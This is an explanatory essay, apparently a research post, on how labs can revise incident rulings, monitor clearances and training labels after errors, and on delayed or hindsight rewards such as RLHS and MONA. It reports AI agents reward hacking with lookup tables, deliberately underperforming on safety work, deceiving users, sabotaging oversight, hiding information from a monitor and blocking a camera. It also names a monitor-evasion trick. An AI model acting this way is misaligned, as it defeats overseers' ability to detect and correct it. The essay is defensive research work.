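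Within 72 hours, a developer may be able to tell which systems an agent entered and how to shut it out. But the developer will rarely know why the agent entered them or whether it did the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins, for instance, changed on both points after publication. A lab that treated its first account as final might fix its procedures without correcting the model's behavior.

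An early ruling is therefore best read as provisional. The lab could state separately what happened, how serious it was and what caused it, give the investigators' confidence in each finding, and set a date for the next review. Investigators may settle the first two within days but take months to determine the cause. Regulators would need to treat amendments as normal. If they take every correction as a sign of bad faith, developers will write first reports so vague that nothing in them could turn out wrong.

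A developer could also abuse provisional rulings by describing an incident as minor while the press is paying attention, then quietly rating it as more serious six months later. To make this harder, regulators could keep every version of a report, tell whoever received the first version about any significant change, and require a final ruling by a fixed date. New and significant evidence could still reopen that final ruling, as in aviation.

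### Old "no incident" rulings from an unreliable monitor

The reporting laws cover incidents that somebody has noticed. In most incident rulings, however, an automated monitor reads a transcript, finds nothing, and closes the run, so nobody files a report that could later be amended. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed it.

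When a monitor turns out to miss far more incidents than the lab thought, the lab has to decide what to do with thousands of old clearances. Suppose a monitor has scanned 100,000 runs, and people have confirmed 90 incidents among those it flagged. The lab believed the monitor caught 90% of incidents, so it assumed there were 100 in total and the monitor had missed 10. Then a test with planted incidents shows that the monitor catches only 30%. At that rate, there were about 300 incidents in total, and the monitor missed about 210 of them.

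The lab missed 21 times as many incidents as it thought, yet 99.8% of the clearances are still right. In the Horizon case, by contrast, a large share of the verdicts was probably wrong. Changing every "no incident" to "incident" would make nearly all of them wrong, and having people reread every transcript would take about 33,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

A better monitor can narrow the search. If it catches 80% of the missed incidents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless runs, it will find 168 incidents and raise about 500 false alarms. People can read those 670 or so transcripts in around 220 hours, and one in four will contain a real incident. The monitor will still miss about 42 incidents. It will miss more if it tends to overlook the same kinds of behavior as the old monitor, which is likely if the two are closely related models, so the lab should test it on those kinds of behavior.

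Even this may be more than a lab wants to do at once. It could start with runs in which the agent had access to the internet or to other people's systems, because someone outside the lab may have suffered damage without knowing it. It might then review runs that supported an important decision, such as a release. If the tests revealed a trick that fools the monitor, such as splitting a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces, the lab can use a simple program to search all its transcripts for it.

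The lab should correct the remaining clearances in bulk, without re-deciding each one. An entry that reads "no incident" should become "no incident found by a monitor that catches about 30% of incidents". This takes one change to a database, and anyone who later wants to cite the clearances as evidence that a model is safe will see the monitor's catch rate. The lab should also tell anyone who has already relied on them, much as the British government had to notify the people whose convictions it had quashed.

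Reopening a case requires the transcripts, so a lab that deletes them after 30 days has made its clearances final in practice, even if its policy allows revision. Keeping every transcript forever is expensive and can endanger users' privacy, so a lab might keep full transcripts only for agents with access to outside systems and a random sample of the rest. The sample would at least let the lab estimate how many incidents it had missed.

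A lab might also prefer not to rescan old runs for legal reasons. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts at the discovery of an incident, so a rescan may create new reporting duties. Anthropic did go back over its old runs, but regulators can't count on every developer to do the same. They could require a rescan whenever a monitor's measured catch rate falls below a preset level, and treat incidents that a developer finds and reports this way more leniently than those that outsiders uncover.

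## Relabeling training data after a model has learned from it

Once an investigator corrects an incident ruling, people can act on the corrected version. Correcting a training label achieves less, because the model has already learned from the old one. If an engineer changes the postage function's label from pass to fail, the model will still go on writing lookup tables.

### Why the model doesn't change

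A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training program uses a label to calculate a small change to the weights and then moves on. In the postage example, the developer sampled eight attempts and the tests passed only the lookup table. A widely used training method called GRPO converts the eight rewards into "advantages", which set how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt:

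$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

One pass and seven fails have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The lookup table therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. With the correct label, all eight attempts would have failed, every advantage would have been zero, and this step would not have changed the model at all. (In practice the formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

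The engineer can't simply subtract the bad step three months later, because every later step started from weights that the bad one had changed. The model also generated the attempts it was trained on, and after the bad step, more of those attempts were lookup tables.

If the wrong label was a preference between two answers, it helped train a reward model, which then scored thousands of other answers. The error may then be in the dataset, the reward model and the trained model, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. It can also spread to models that weren't trained on the label. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained six models on another model's transcripts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning.

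### Random errors

Some wrong labels do too little damage to justify a repair. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. In a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts, they changed every pass to a fail and every fail to a pass. They then measured the model with correct tests on 90 other problems. The average score was 0.890 without reversals. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that score with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough, and the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

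The model copes because reversing a whole group turns each advantage into its exact opposite. If a share $p$ of groups is reversed, the average push on an attempt is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20%, training still pushes in the right direction with 60% of its full strength. At 50%, the pushes cancel out.

The design made the errors less harmful to training, however. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts instead of 10% of whole groups, the final score was 0.863 instead of 0.883, although this comparison rests on few runs. They also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so an error in one round of training was usually gone in the next, whereas a wrong label in a stored dataset is repeated every time the model trains on it.

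Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of such persistent errors. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right, for example because the problem had several valid solutions. They removed such cases from the whole set and trained a model on 12,769 problems with wrong answers. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points.

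Those wrong answers came from the same base model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so the labels rewarded it for mistakes it already tended to make. To test whether ordinary human errors also matter, they hand-corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original 600 were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected version, which is a real loss, but 62% of the original examples had errors.

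### Systematic errors

A model can learn to trigger a grader's systematic errors but not its random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals using a grader designed to make one kind of mistake. In the experiment described earlier, rewarding the word "python" destroyed the model's accuracy. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, rather than just insert the word into its answers.

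Other flaws had quite different effects:

- A grader that rejected every answer in English mainly delayed progress. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.
- A grader that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. With nearly everything earning full reward, the model had little left to learn from and stalled.
- A grader that rewarded the word "Certainly" also made the model stall, but did not ruin it, because answers that open with that word usually go on to do the arithmetic properly.

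Egashira and colleagues explain the differences by how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and whether it usually accompanies right or wrong answers. The number of errors a grader makes is a poor guide to the damage it does. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage.

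Rewarding errors can also change behavior on unrelated tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that models rewarded through reinforcement learning for insecure code or for inaccurate health, legal or car-maintenance advice became more likely to express malicious intentions or promote crime when asked about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

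Few labs would reward bad advice this consistently by accident, so a smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the postage case. Models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment, but they deceived users, made up facts and sabotaged oversight more often. A lab that finds many rewarded lookup tables should therefore test the model for dishonesty as well as for special-casing.

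The proportion of bad data matters, but no single safe level emerges. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. An internal feature that they associate with toxic characters became more active at 5%, a level at which the tests found no misbehavior.

### Repairs, from the dataset to the model

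The simplest repair is to correct the dataset for the next training run. This doesn't change the existing model, but it stops later models from learning the same error. Zhu and Kang had one person propose each correction and a second person verify it, which is slow. Faulty tests take less work to fix because one test produces labels for every attempt at a task. *Checking the Checkers* reports an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. It also describes an audit in which repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. The lab should also screen any transcripts from the affected model in the new dataset, or the next model may learn to cheat too.

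A lab can go further by retraining the reward model and rescoring stored experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) did this with simulated robots. A teacher repeatedly chose the better of two short clips, a reward model learned from these choices, and the robot trained on the model's scores. Whenever the reward model changed, the program rescored everything the robot had done so far. This reinterpreted old experience, much as Demski wanted old feedback to be reinterpreted.

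This worked because the robot kept learning from its store of past actions, so corrected scores could gradually override what it had learned from the old ones. Reinforcement learning for language models usually trains on new attempts by the current model and discards old ones. Rescoring old transcripts doesn't change the model's weights by itself, but the rescored transcripts are still useful, for instance as fine-tuning examples.

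The next repair changes the trained model directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from bad answers and work back to the preferences that encouraged them:

1. They have the trained model answer 500 prompts, and mark the answers that score below a threshold as unsatisfactory.
2. For each bad answer, they search the training preferences for similar ones. Each preference and each answer is a list of numbers taken from inside the reward model. The program adds preferences, nearest first, until some weighted average of them matches the bad answer.
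3. They run the reward model's training in reverse on those preferences, which weakens their influence.
4. They fine-tune the language model to score well on the bad prompts under the revised reward model, with a penalty for changing its behavior on the prompts it already answered well.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the same model before any reinforcement learning. Across eight combinations of model, task and training method, the repaired model's win rate was 4 to 13 percentage points higher than the unrepaired model's. For a small dialogue model, for example, the win rate rose from 68.0% to 78.5%. The gains over the unrepaired models were smaller across all 500 prompts than on the bad ones, so the repair may have slightly harmed some good answers.

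The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The main comparison is with models that received no additional tuning, so the tuning itself may explain part of the gain. The search also selects preferences because they resemble a bad answer, whether or not an annotator made a mistake. Some of these preferences may be useful for other prompts, which is one reason Liu and colleagues don't delete them and retrain. A lab shouldn't change the recorded labels based on this search alone.

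Further training on good examples is an even simpler way to repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become misaligned by learning insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its score on their misalignment test to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code.

A patch like this can hide a problem, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then looked almost entirely aligned on ordinary questions. When the prompt told them to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original bad data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is still rare but about ten times the ordinary rate. The effect was much larger when the researchers instead mixed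 the two kinds of data from the start. A model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code passed the test on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers to the same prompt 22.3% of the time. So after patching the postage model, a lab should test it on tasks where it can read the test file, because the old behavior is most likely to survive there.

The most thorough repair is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from earlier in training. If a lab began using a faulty test at step 6,000 of 10,000, it can go back to a checkpoint from step 5,900 and repeat the last 4,100 steps with a better test. The lab needs a record of which labels each step used, and it must also repeat any training done after those 10,000 steps, including safety training. If the bad data entered near the beginning, returning to a clean checkpoint means starting almost from scratch. Wang and colleagues advise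 developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, and errors there also take the least retraining to undo.

Occasional accurate grading during training can prevent some of this damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models while alternating between a flawed grader and a perfectly accurate one. When they used the accurate grader once every ten steps, the flaws that had made models stall mostly only slowed them down. The "python" model still collapsed at that rate, but not when every second step used the accurate grader. In most cases the models became accurate but kept producing the word or pattern that the flawed grader rewarded, combining it with correct reasoning.

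### When the lab has found only some of the bad labels

Even full retraining removes only the errors somebody has found. Computer scientists have studied this problem as a form of machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. These methods were originally meant to protect privacy. If a person asks a company to delete their photographs, the company knows exactly which ones to remove, and a model retrained without them is the ideal result. As *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out, a retrained model is no longer the ideal result when some of the bad data remain in the training set undetected.

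In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues measured how much this matters for image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a small pattern of white pixels to some training images and gave all of those images the same wrong label, so the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. In another, they swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave several unlearning methods a random sample of the mislabeled images.

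Bad images made up only 1% of the data, but retraining without the known ones failed to remove the damage even when 80% of them had been identified. In a set of 50,000 images, 500 would be bad, and finding 400 would leave 100, which can be enough for the classifier to learn the same error again. One method, which weakens the parts of the network that matter most to the known bad images, removed the effect of the white pixels when only 10% of the bad images had been identified. But it noticeably lowered accuracy on other images, and it failed completely on the swapped labels.

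These results come from classifiers trained on deliberately corrupted data, and language models may respond differently. They are still a reason not to retrain as soon as somebody has found most of the bad labels. It is better to use the known errors to search for the rest first. This is feasible for lookup tables, because a program can search for code that contains the expected prices. Mistaken preferences may have no such mark, so searching for them could be hopeless. Goel and colleagues note that a small sample of subtle errors may not contain enough information to identify the others.

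The known errors also need to be a representative sample. Goel and colleagues assume they are a random selection, as they would be if the lab audited labels at random. Errors found through appeals are mostly false fails, so a method that learns from them would have little information for removing the effects of false passes.

### A worked example of what repairs cost

Suppose a lab has 100,000 labels and 5% of them are wrong. Rechecking them all costs $50,000, at $0.50 per label. The reviewers find and correct 90% of the 5,000 errors, or 4,500. The next model will be trained on the corrected dataset, but the lab must still decide what to do about the present model, which has already learned from the errors. Let $h$ be the harm, in dollars, that each uncorrected error causes through one model. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

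| Repair | Cost | Errors whose effect it removes | Worth choosing if $h$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the dataset | $50,000 | 4,500, in the next model | $11 |
| Retrain the reward model, rescore and continue training | $15,000 | 1,125, in the present model | $13 |
| Remove bad preferences from the reward model and adjust the present model | $60,000 | 2,700, in the present model | $29 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retrain | $300,000 | 4,500, in the present model | $133 |

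The last three rows are alternatives that use the corrected labels. A lab should compare each with the next cheapest option as well as with doing nothing. If two repairs cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ and remove the effects of $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, the more expensive one is worth choosing when

$$h > \frac{C_2 - C_1}{n_2 - n_1}$$

Going back to a checkpoint would be better than leaving the model alone if each error does at least $67 of harm. But if each error does less than $133 of harm, adjusting the model is better than going back, because going back costs $240,000 more and removes the effects of only 1,800 more errors.

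If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the costs stayed the same, every threshold would be five times as high. Correcting the dataset would then pay only if each error did at least $56 of harm.

The example also assumes that reviewers never change a correct label to a wrong one. If they wrongly overturned 10% of the correct labels, as the experts in the study of teaching videos did, they would introduce 9,500 new errors while fixing 4,500. Narrowing the search first helps. If a program can pick out 10,000 suspicious labels that include 4,000 of the wrong ones, rechecking them costs $5,000, fixes 3,600 errors for about $1.39 each, and puts only 6,000 correct labels at risk.

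A fixed harm per error is a reasonable approximation for scattered mistakes. The experiments with random errors suggest $h$ is small when the error rate is low, so the lab may decide to correct the dataset and leave the model alone. The harm from systematic errors isn't proportional to their number, because they all train the model into the same habit, and correcting most of them may not remove it. For these errors, the lab should instead estimate the harm the habit does and the chance that each repair will eliminate it.

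Suppose the habit of writing lookup tables would cost customers $2 million. Adjusting the model has a 50% chance of removing the habit, and retraining from a checkpoint has a 90% chance. The extra 40 percentage points are worth $800,000, which is more than the extra $240,000 that retraining costs. If the habit would cost customers only $500,000, the extra chance would be worth $200,000, and adjusting the model would be the better choice.

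For a small model, retraining may cost less than relabeling. Each of Plesner and colleagues' training runs used about 64 hours of high-end chip time, which would cost about $192 at $3 an hour. If Zhu and Kang's two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of the 600 database examples, the work took 200 hours, which would cost $10,000 at $50 an hour. A lab working at this scale should retrain whenever it has better labels. A lab training the largest models has more reason to get the labels right before training, if necessary by waiting to see a behavior's consequences before labeling it.

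### Changing the goal instead of the verdict

Researchers also use "relabeling" for hindsight relabeling, which changes the goal of a failed attempt so that the attempt becomes a success at something else. This doesn't correct any errors. The technique began in robotics in 2017 with hindsight experience replay. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that is told to go to the blue flag but reaches the red one. The agent failed, but its path still shows how to reach the red flag.

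Li and colleagues apply relabeling to language models that carry out simulated household tasks. A second model reads each finished transcript and lists every goal the agent achieved. In one case, the agent was told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet but put a mug on a fridge instead. The second model also marks which actions contributed to the new goal, so training ignores the rest. This raised success rates on one benchmark by 8–32%. An agent trained this way with less than a quarter of the benchmark's correct demonstrations did better than agents trained in the usual way on all of them.

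Relabeling can be cheap. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabeled 3,000 failed transcripts for $2.98 in about 26 minutes. Models trained on both relabeled and successful transcripts outperformed models trained only on successful ones by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the customer's price limit. The comparison is sound, so the transcript can be relabeled as an answer to a customer with a higher limit. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that can't yet do a task at all, training them on what their failed attempts did accomplish.

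In all these cases the original fail was correct and should stay in the record. The agent did not reach the blue flag. If a lab overwrote its fails with hindsight passes, a success rate calculated from the same file would make a poor agent look excellent.

The new labels can also be wrong. Ding had one model propose each new goal and a different model check it. Together with other filtering, this reduced the share of bad relabels from 5.9% to 2.9%. The check cost an extra $1.20. Mathematics needs particular care. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes changing the target in an arithmetic prompt to match the result the model reached. If the task is to make 24 from 3, 8 and 1, and the model writes 3 × 8 + 1 = 25, changing the target to 25 gives a valid example. But if the model wrote 3 × 8 = 25, the same change would reward a false multiplication.

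Cheating is a harder case. A lab could relabel the postage transcript with the goal "return these ten listed prices", which the function achieves. But Dubiński and colleagues found that changing the request doesn't make bad examples safe. They trained a model on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for teaching purposes. It behaved well on ordinary prompts, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled those requests. A model trained on relabeled lookup tables might likewise learn to cheat whenever a task looks similar. Hindsight relabeling suits honest failures better, and the lab should not use it on transcripts of cheating.

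## Delaying a verdict until its consequences are known

A lab can avoid some revisions by issuing its verdict later. If the developer had waited three months to grade the postage function, somebody would have read the code by then, and no model would have learned from the false pass. But a lab can't delay every verdict. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and release decisions have deadlines. Some consequences also appear only because a lab used the verdict. OpenAI, for example, would not have discovered its goblin problem by holding back the labels.

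### Why immediate feedback can reward pleasing answers

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Admitting this would disappoint the customer, so if the shop asks for a rating at the end of the chat, the chatbot gets a better rating by falsely saying yes. The customer won't discover the error until the television arrives, after the rating has been given. Training on such ratings makes false answers more common.

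Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace this to the fact that an immediate rating contains a prediction. The person has to guess how things will turn out, and the answer they are rating influences the guess. A model can therefore raise its ratings by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the evaluator some likely consequences first:

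1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model (here, a language model that predicts what happens next) simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The evaluator rates the chatbot, knowing both the conversation and the result.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings in the usual way.

Unlike hindsight relabeling, this keeps the original goal. The customer still wanted 8K, and the evaluator judges the chatbot by that.

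An earlier abstract of *RLHS* says that simply delaying human feedback would also reduce the problem. But real people would then have to buy the wrong television before anyone learned from it, which simulation avoids. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't affect it. The developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that exaggerating a television's qualities raises the customer's hopes without improving the simulated result.

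Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose that a benefit counts for $\gamma$ times as much with each step of delay, and that the best and worst possible benefits in one step differ by $R$. If the evaluator sees only the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

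With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the maximum error is 9 when the evaluator sees almost nothing ($N = 0$), about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. So a lab doesn't have to wait for every consequence, but may have to wait a long time if the important ones come late. The formula assumes that what the evaluator sees is correct.

### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario the chatbot could see the details of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The researchers set true utility at 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase was unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,800 when $1,500 would have been enough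 scored 0.83.

The table shows the shopping results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

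Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the less accurate model simulated the consequences. Even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1, because sometimes no option is suitable and the best result is 0, so an average of 0.18 is better than it may look.

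In a test, 200 people at first rated the two kinds of chatbot almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first rating fell to 2.65 and the second was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. Training with hindsight also helped on other subjects. A chatbot trained this way only on shopping scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 before the training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

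These are large effects, but the participants learned the outcome within minutes and didn't have to use a television over time. The outcome was also easy to state, since a product either met the requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. Simulating what happens to a company that builds its software on an agent's code for a year is much harder.

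### Late scores and a model that has moved on

If a score depends on a slow set of tests or a human reviewer, the lab can pause training until it arrives or carry on without it. Pausing leaves expensive computers idle. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that asynchronous training is now the standard way to train large language models at scale. In this method, generating answers and updating the model proceed separately. The paper's version ran 2.46 times faster per step than ordinary training and remained stable when learning from answers up to 50 updates old.

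An old answer is misleading partly because the current model might not write it. Engineers usually correct for this with an importance ratio, which is the probability that the current model would write the answer divided by the probability that the old model would. For a long transcript, this ratio is the product of thousands of per-word ratios. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 words, the ratio is about 21,000. Most methods cap the ratio because a single transcript could otherwise dominate a training step.

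*COPC* (2026) describes another problem, which it calls advantage staleness. The estimated value of a step depends on how the old model continued from there. If the old model planned a program well but coded it badly, the plan gets a low score, even though the current model could have finished the program properly. Reweighting the answers doesn't correct this estimate.

Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, considers a lab that has a fast, rough score immediately and a slow, accurate one several steps later. Ordinary training uses the fast score and discards the slow one. Raj's method keeps each unfinished case in a queue. When the slow score arrives, the method adds a correction to the advantage used in the next training step:

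$$\delta = \alpha \, w(\Delta) \, \min(1, \rho) \, (r_{\text{slow}} - r_{\text{fast}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the delay in training steps, $w$ is a weight that shrinks with age, $\rho$ is the importance ratio, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength, normally 1. Raj's age weight falls only to 0.95 after 50 steps.

Suppose the postage function scores 1 on the tests, and fifty steps later a reviewer who reads the code gives it 0. If the model has become three times as likely to write that function in the meantime, the cap reduces the ratio to 1, and the correction is −0.95. If the model has become half as likely to write it, the correction is −0.48. This method is a compromise between delay and revision, because the fast score has already influenced the model by the time the slow one arrives.

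Raj proves that the corrections add up on average to

$$(1-\eta) \times \text{the total expected gap between slow and fast scores}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the correction that goes missing. If 15% of the slow scores never arrive and the rest count fully, the total correction is 85% of what it should be. For the total to be exactly right, three conditions must hold:

- Every slow score arrives, and the weights add up to 1. If the delay is always the same, the lab can set $\alpha$ to cancel the age weight.
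- The capped ratio averages 1. This is exactly true only if the model hasn't changed. With a cap of 1, the average falls as the old and current models diverge, and if they differ by 0.2 on a standard measure (total variation distance), it is 0.8.
- For a given answer, the ratio is independent of the gap between the two scores. This may fail in practice, because a generous fast score makes the model more likely to repeat the answer, which raises the ratio.

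The proof covers the total correction, not the finished model. The method never undoes the original training step, so the model may have produced more lookup tables and learned from them during the fifty steps in between.

The experiments are small. In a toy decision problem with three states and two actions, the method reduced the bias of the learned behavior by a factor of 47.9. Pausing training until the slow scores arrived reduced it by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long as ordinary training. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these results are better evidence that the method saves time than that it is more accurate than pausing. In a problem with 20 states and eight actions, the method reduced the bias by a factor of 4.65 on average. Raj also compared advantages for 500 real chatbot answers, without training a model on them. The method reduced the error by a factor of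 1.38 when the delay was constant, but made almost no difference when the delay varied. This evidence gives no reason to expect the method to handle a delay of three months, and a lab that learns of an error that late would still have to repair a trained model.

### Rewarding outcomes also rewards influence over them

Apart from any engineering problems with late scores, rewarding a model for how things turn out also rewards it for influencing the outcome in unwanted ways, or for influencing whoever judges it later. Suppose a lab grades the postage agent by the number of customer complaints after three months. A correct function would lead to few complaints, but so would a wrong function and a broken complaint form.

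Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when it takes at least two actions, neither of which would be enough alone. It is hard to police because each action can look harmless. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which rewards an action gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, usually discounted:

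$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$r_1 + \text{approval}_1$$

An agent trained this way can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

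They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The graders checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, as if all ten sample parcels cost $5 to send. It then wrote trivial code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
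- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the "correct" decision, whereas cash flow predicted only 70% of decisions. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
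- **A blocked camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. MONA prevented this.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's published data for a neural network playing the camera game. The network cheated in 91.5% of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA, and with MONA it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

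The approval in that game came from a perfect source, which no real lab has. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, the best version still never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The result shows that good approval is hard to build, but it is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

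MONA also wouldn't have prevented the original lookup table. Farquhar and colleagues give nearly the same example and point out that such cheating takes only one action, so the grader has to recognize it. Dividing the work into smaller actions can help, provided the overseer can judge each one.

A system trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored it badly. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to train current systems with MONA, and proposed it for much more capable ones whose strategies people can't evaluate. They would use it earlier in special cases, for instance if a lab can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't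 trust its monitor to catch them.

### Whether simulated consequences escape the objection

Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight simulation as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step problem, but warn that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step reward hacking. Their evidence is a variant of the loan experiment in which a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the rewritten application. The researchers used the result as the approval score for the rewriting. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it still learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

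The chatbot's position is similar. Its answer influences a simulated customer, the customer makes a choice, and the result determines the reward. Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops the chatbot from distorting the prediction of what a television will do, but the chatbot can still steer the customer toward whatever earns a good simulated result.

In the shopping experiment, that steering was harmless because the reward depended on what customers wanted, a suitable product. In the loan experiment, the reward depended on accurate decisions, but the developer also wanted them to ignore nationality. Whether steering is harmful therefore depends mainly on whether the outcome measure includes everything the developer cares about. If the simulation never includes a television breaking down after two years, the reward won't teach the chatbot to avoid unreliable brands, and it may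 learn to prefer them if they are cheaper.

Simulation removes some opportunities for influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out. For example, a chatbot trained on simulated purchases can't earn reward by disabling a real complaint form. They rank rewards based on simulated outcomes as safer than rewards based on real outcomes, but less safe than rewards based on an overseer's own predictions.

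A lab can therefore use hindsight simulation with some confidence for short tasks in which the outcome is easy to state and the model only gives advice. Outcome rewards are much riskier for an agent that takes hundreds of actions and can alter logs, tests or the information its reviewers see. It is safer to reward such an agent based on an overseer's judgment of each action, even if the agent learns less.

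### Delay without rewarding the outcome

The objection applies to rewarding observed outcomes, not to taking longer over a verdict. MONA's approval can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project or open a prediction market, in which people bet on how useful an action will be. However, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong. An expert who spends a week reading an agent's code can still reach a much better verdict than one who spends a minute, without rewarding the agent for what happens during that week.

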